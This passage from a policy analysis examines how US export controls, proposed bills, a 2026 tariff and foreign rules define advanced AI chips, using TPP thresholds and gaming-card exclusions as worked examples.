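The November 2026 control on remote access, in the new § 744.24, depends instead on how a data center uses its chips. It applies if the data center gives companies from Macau or a D:5 country access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case.

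The control still applies after the chips arrive. If a data center later starts to provide that much computing power to Chinese companies, its owner or operator may need a license, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centers that were already doing so on November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Building American chips into foreign equipment doesn't avoid the control, because, as Morrison Foerster explains, the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply. The firm also thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements could be challenged.

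A control based on how chips are used fits BIS's concern with large groups of chips better than one based on what the chips were designed or marketed for, but it has to rely on what the exporter knows. A wholesaler that sells to 50 shops, for example, may never find out that one data center bought most of the cards.

The European operator in the earlier example could rent 4,000 RTX 5080s to a Chinese company because this control doesn't cover cards that meet the non-datacenter exclusion. Only 3,332 of them in a hall would exceed 12,000,000 TPP, and the hall's supplier could send any number without a license under § 744.24.

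Whether excluded cards count toward the total for other cards is less clear. Suppose that the operator also orders 500 RTX 5090s for the same Chinese customer:

| Cards | Combined TPP | In 3A090? |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 RTX 5080s | 14.4 million | No |
| 500 RTX 5090s | 3.4 million | Yes |
| All 4,500 | 17.8 million | Only the RTX 5090s |

If only covered cards count, the total is 3.4 million and the supplier of the RTX 5090s doesn't need a license under the new control. If every card counts, the total is 17.8 million and the supplier needs one. Counting every card seems the better reading, because Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as the total that the data center provides to these companies, and anyone can calculate TPP for an excluded card. An exporter should ask BIS before assuming that only covered cards count.

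An older control based on use covers gaming cards, but only in China and the other D:5 countries. Section 744.23 requires a license for many ordinary chips and computers if the exporter knows they are for a supercomputer there. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet, which is enough space for about 400 server racks. The RTX 5080 performs about 56 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so about 3,600 of them in one system would qualify, regardless of how Nvidia markets the card.

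The Bureau of Industry and Security recognized that this definition might increasingly cover commercial data centers. In the last of its 2023 questions, it asked how to focus the control on supercomputers that support foreign governments.

BIS could treat gaming cards the same way under § 744.24. The control would cover any chip that meets the performance thresholds of 3A090, even if the exclusion applies. It would start at thousands of cards, so people buying one for a home computer would not be affected. Distributors would have to ask more questions about large orders, but they already have good reason to ask them.

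### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have defined advanced chips in several ways. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it would require exporters to equip chips in ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090 with security mechanisms, which could include regular checks of a chip's location. A definition by ECCN is short and stays current when BIS changes the list. It also keeps the exclusion, so an RTX 4090 would need the mechanism but an RTX 5080 would not. The maker of the RTX 5880 Ada would have to decide whether the card is for data centers before it knew whether to build in the mechanism.

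The GAIN AI Act would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, but negotiators left it out of the final version that December. Under its statement of policy, the government would deny licenses for the most powerful AI chips, including those with a TPP of 4,800 or above. Read literally, that threshold covers both the H200 and the RTX 5090, a gaming card that the bill's sponsors presumably did not mean to include.

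Representative Brian Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block some chip exports, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. If Congress reviews only license applications, the bill would make classification more important, because a company that classified its card outside 3A090 would avoid congressional review as well as licensing review.

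The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any of these proposals it has not passed by then will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

### The January 2026 tariff

President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips on January 14, 2026, the day before the rule on exports to China took effect. The tariff uses TPP and memory bandwidth, but with upper as well as lower limits:

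| TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Product that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Above 14,000 and below 17,500 | Above 4,500 and below 5,000 | H200 |
| Above 20,800 and below 21,100 | Above 5,800 and below 6,200 | MI325X |

These limits effectively identify two products without naming them. They would be useless for an export control, because a maker could avoid the control by making its chip slightly faster. They suit a tariff on particular goods already on sale.

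The tariff also has exemptions based on use. It does not apply to chips for data centers in the United States or to chips for consumer uses outside data centers. It therefore falls largely on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China, the route that the export rule requires for the more lenient review. An importer can usually say where its chips are going, so a test of actual use is easier to apply here than a test of the maker's purpose would be.

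### Controls in other countries

The Semiconductor Industry Association complained in 2024 that even governments with similar lists of controlled goods had not adopted end-use controls like those of BIS. Some governments have acted since, including Malaysia, which in July 2025 began to require a permit and 30 days' notice for the export or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. Because that definition depends on the technology's origin, a similar Chinese chip would not need the permit.

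The European Union, Japan and Britain control powerful computers under a list that they agreed with the United States and other countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement. This list uses Adjusted Peak Performance, the older measure that AMD still publishes for its server processors. The measure counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more and multiplies their rate by 0.9 for such processors. The limit for a computer is 70 trillion weighted operations per second.

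The measure used to separate gaming cards from data-center chips very well, because scientific computing needs 64-bit arithmetic and games do not. For servers with eight chips each, it gives these results:

| Chips in the server | 64-bit speed per chip, in trillions of operations per second | Adjusted Peak Performance from the eight chips | Above 70? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 34 | 245 | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | 1.3 | 9 | No |
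| B300 | 1.3 | 9 | No |

The B300, a newer Nvidia chip for AI data centers, has about ten times the TPP of the RTX 4090. Nvidia removed most of the chip's 64-bit circuits to make room for the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use. As a result, a measure based on 64-bit arithmetic makes a server full of B300s look like a server full of gaming cards. Nvidia had commercial reasons for this change even without a control to avoid, so BIS would have to keep reviewing any technical replacement for "designed or marketed for data centers" even if chipmakers never tried to get around it.
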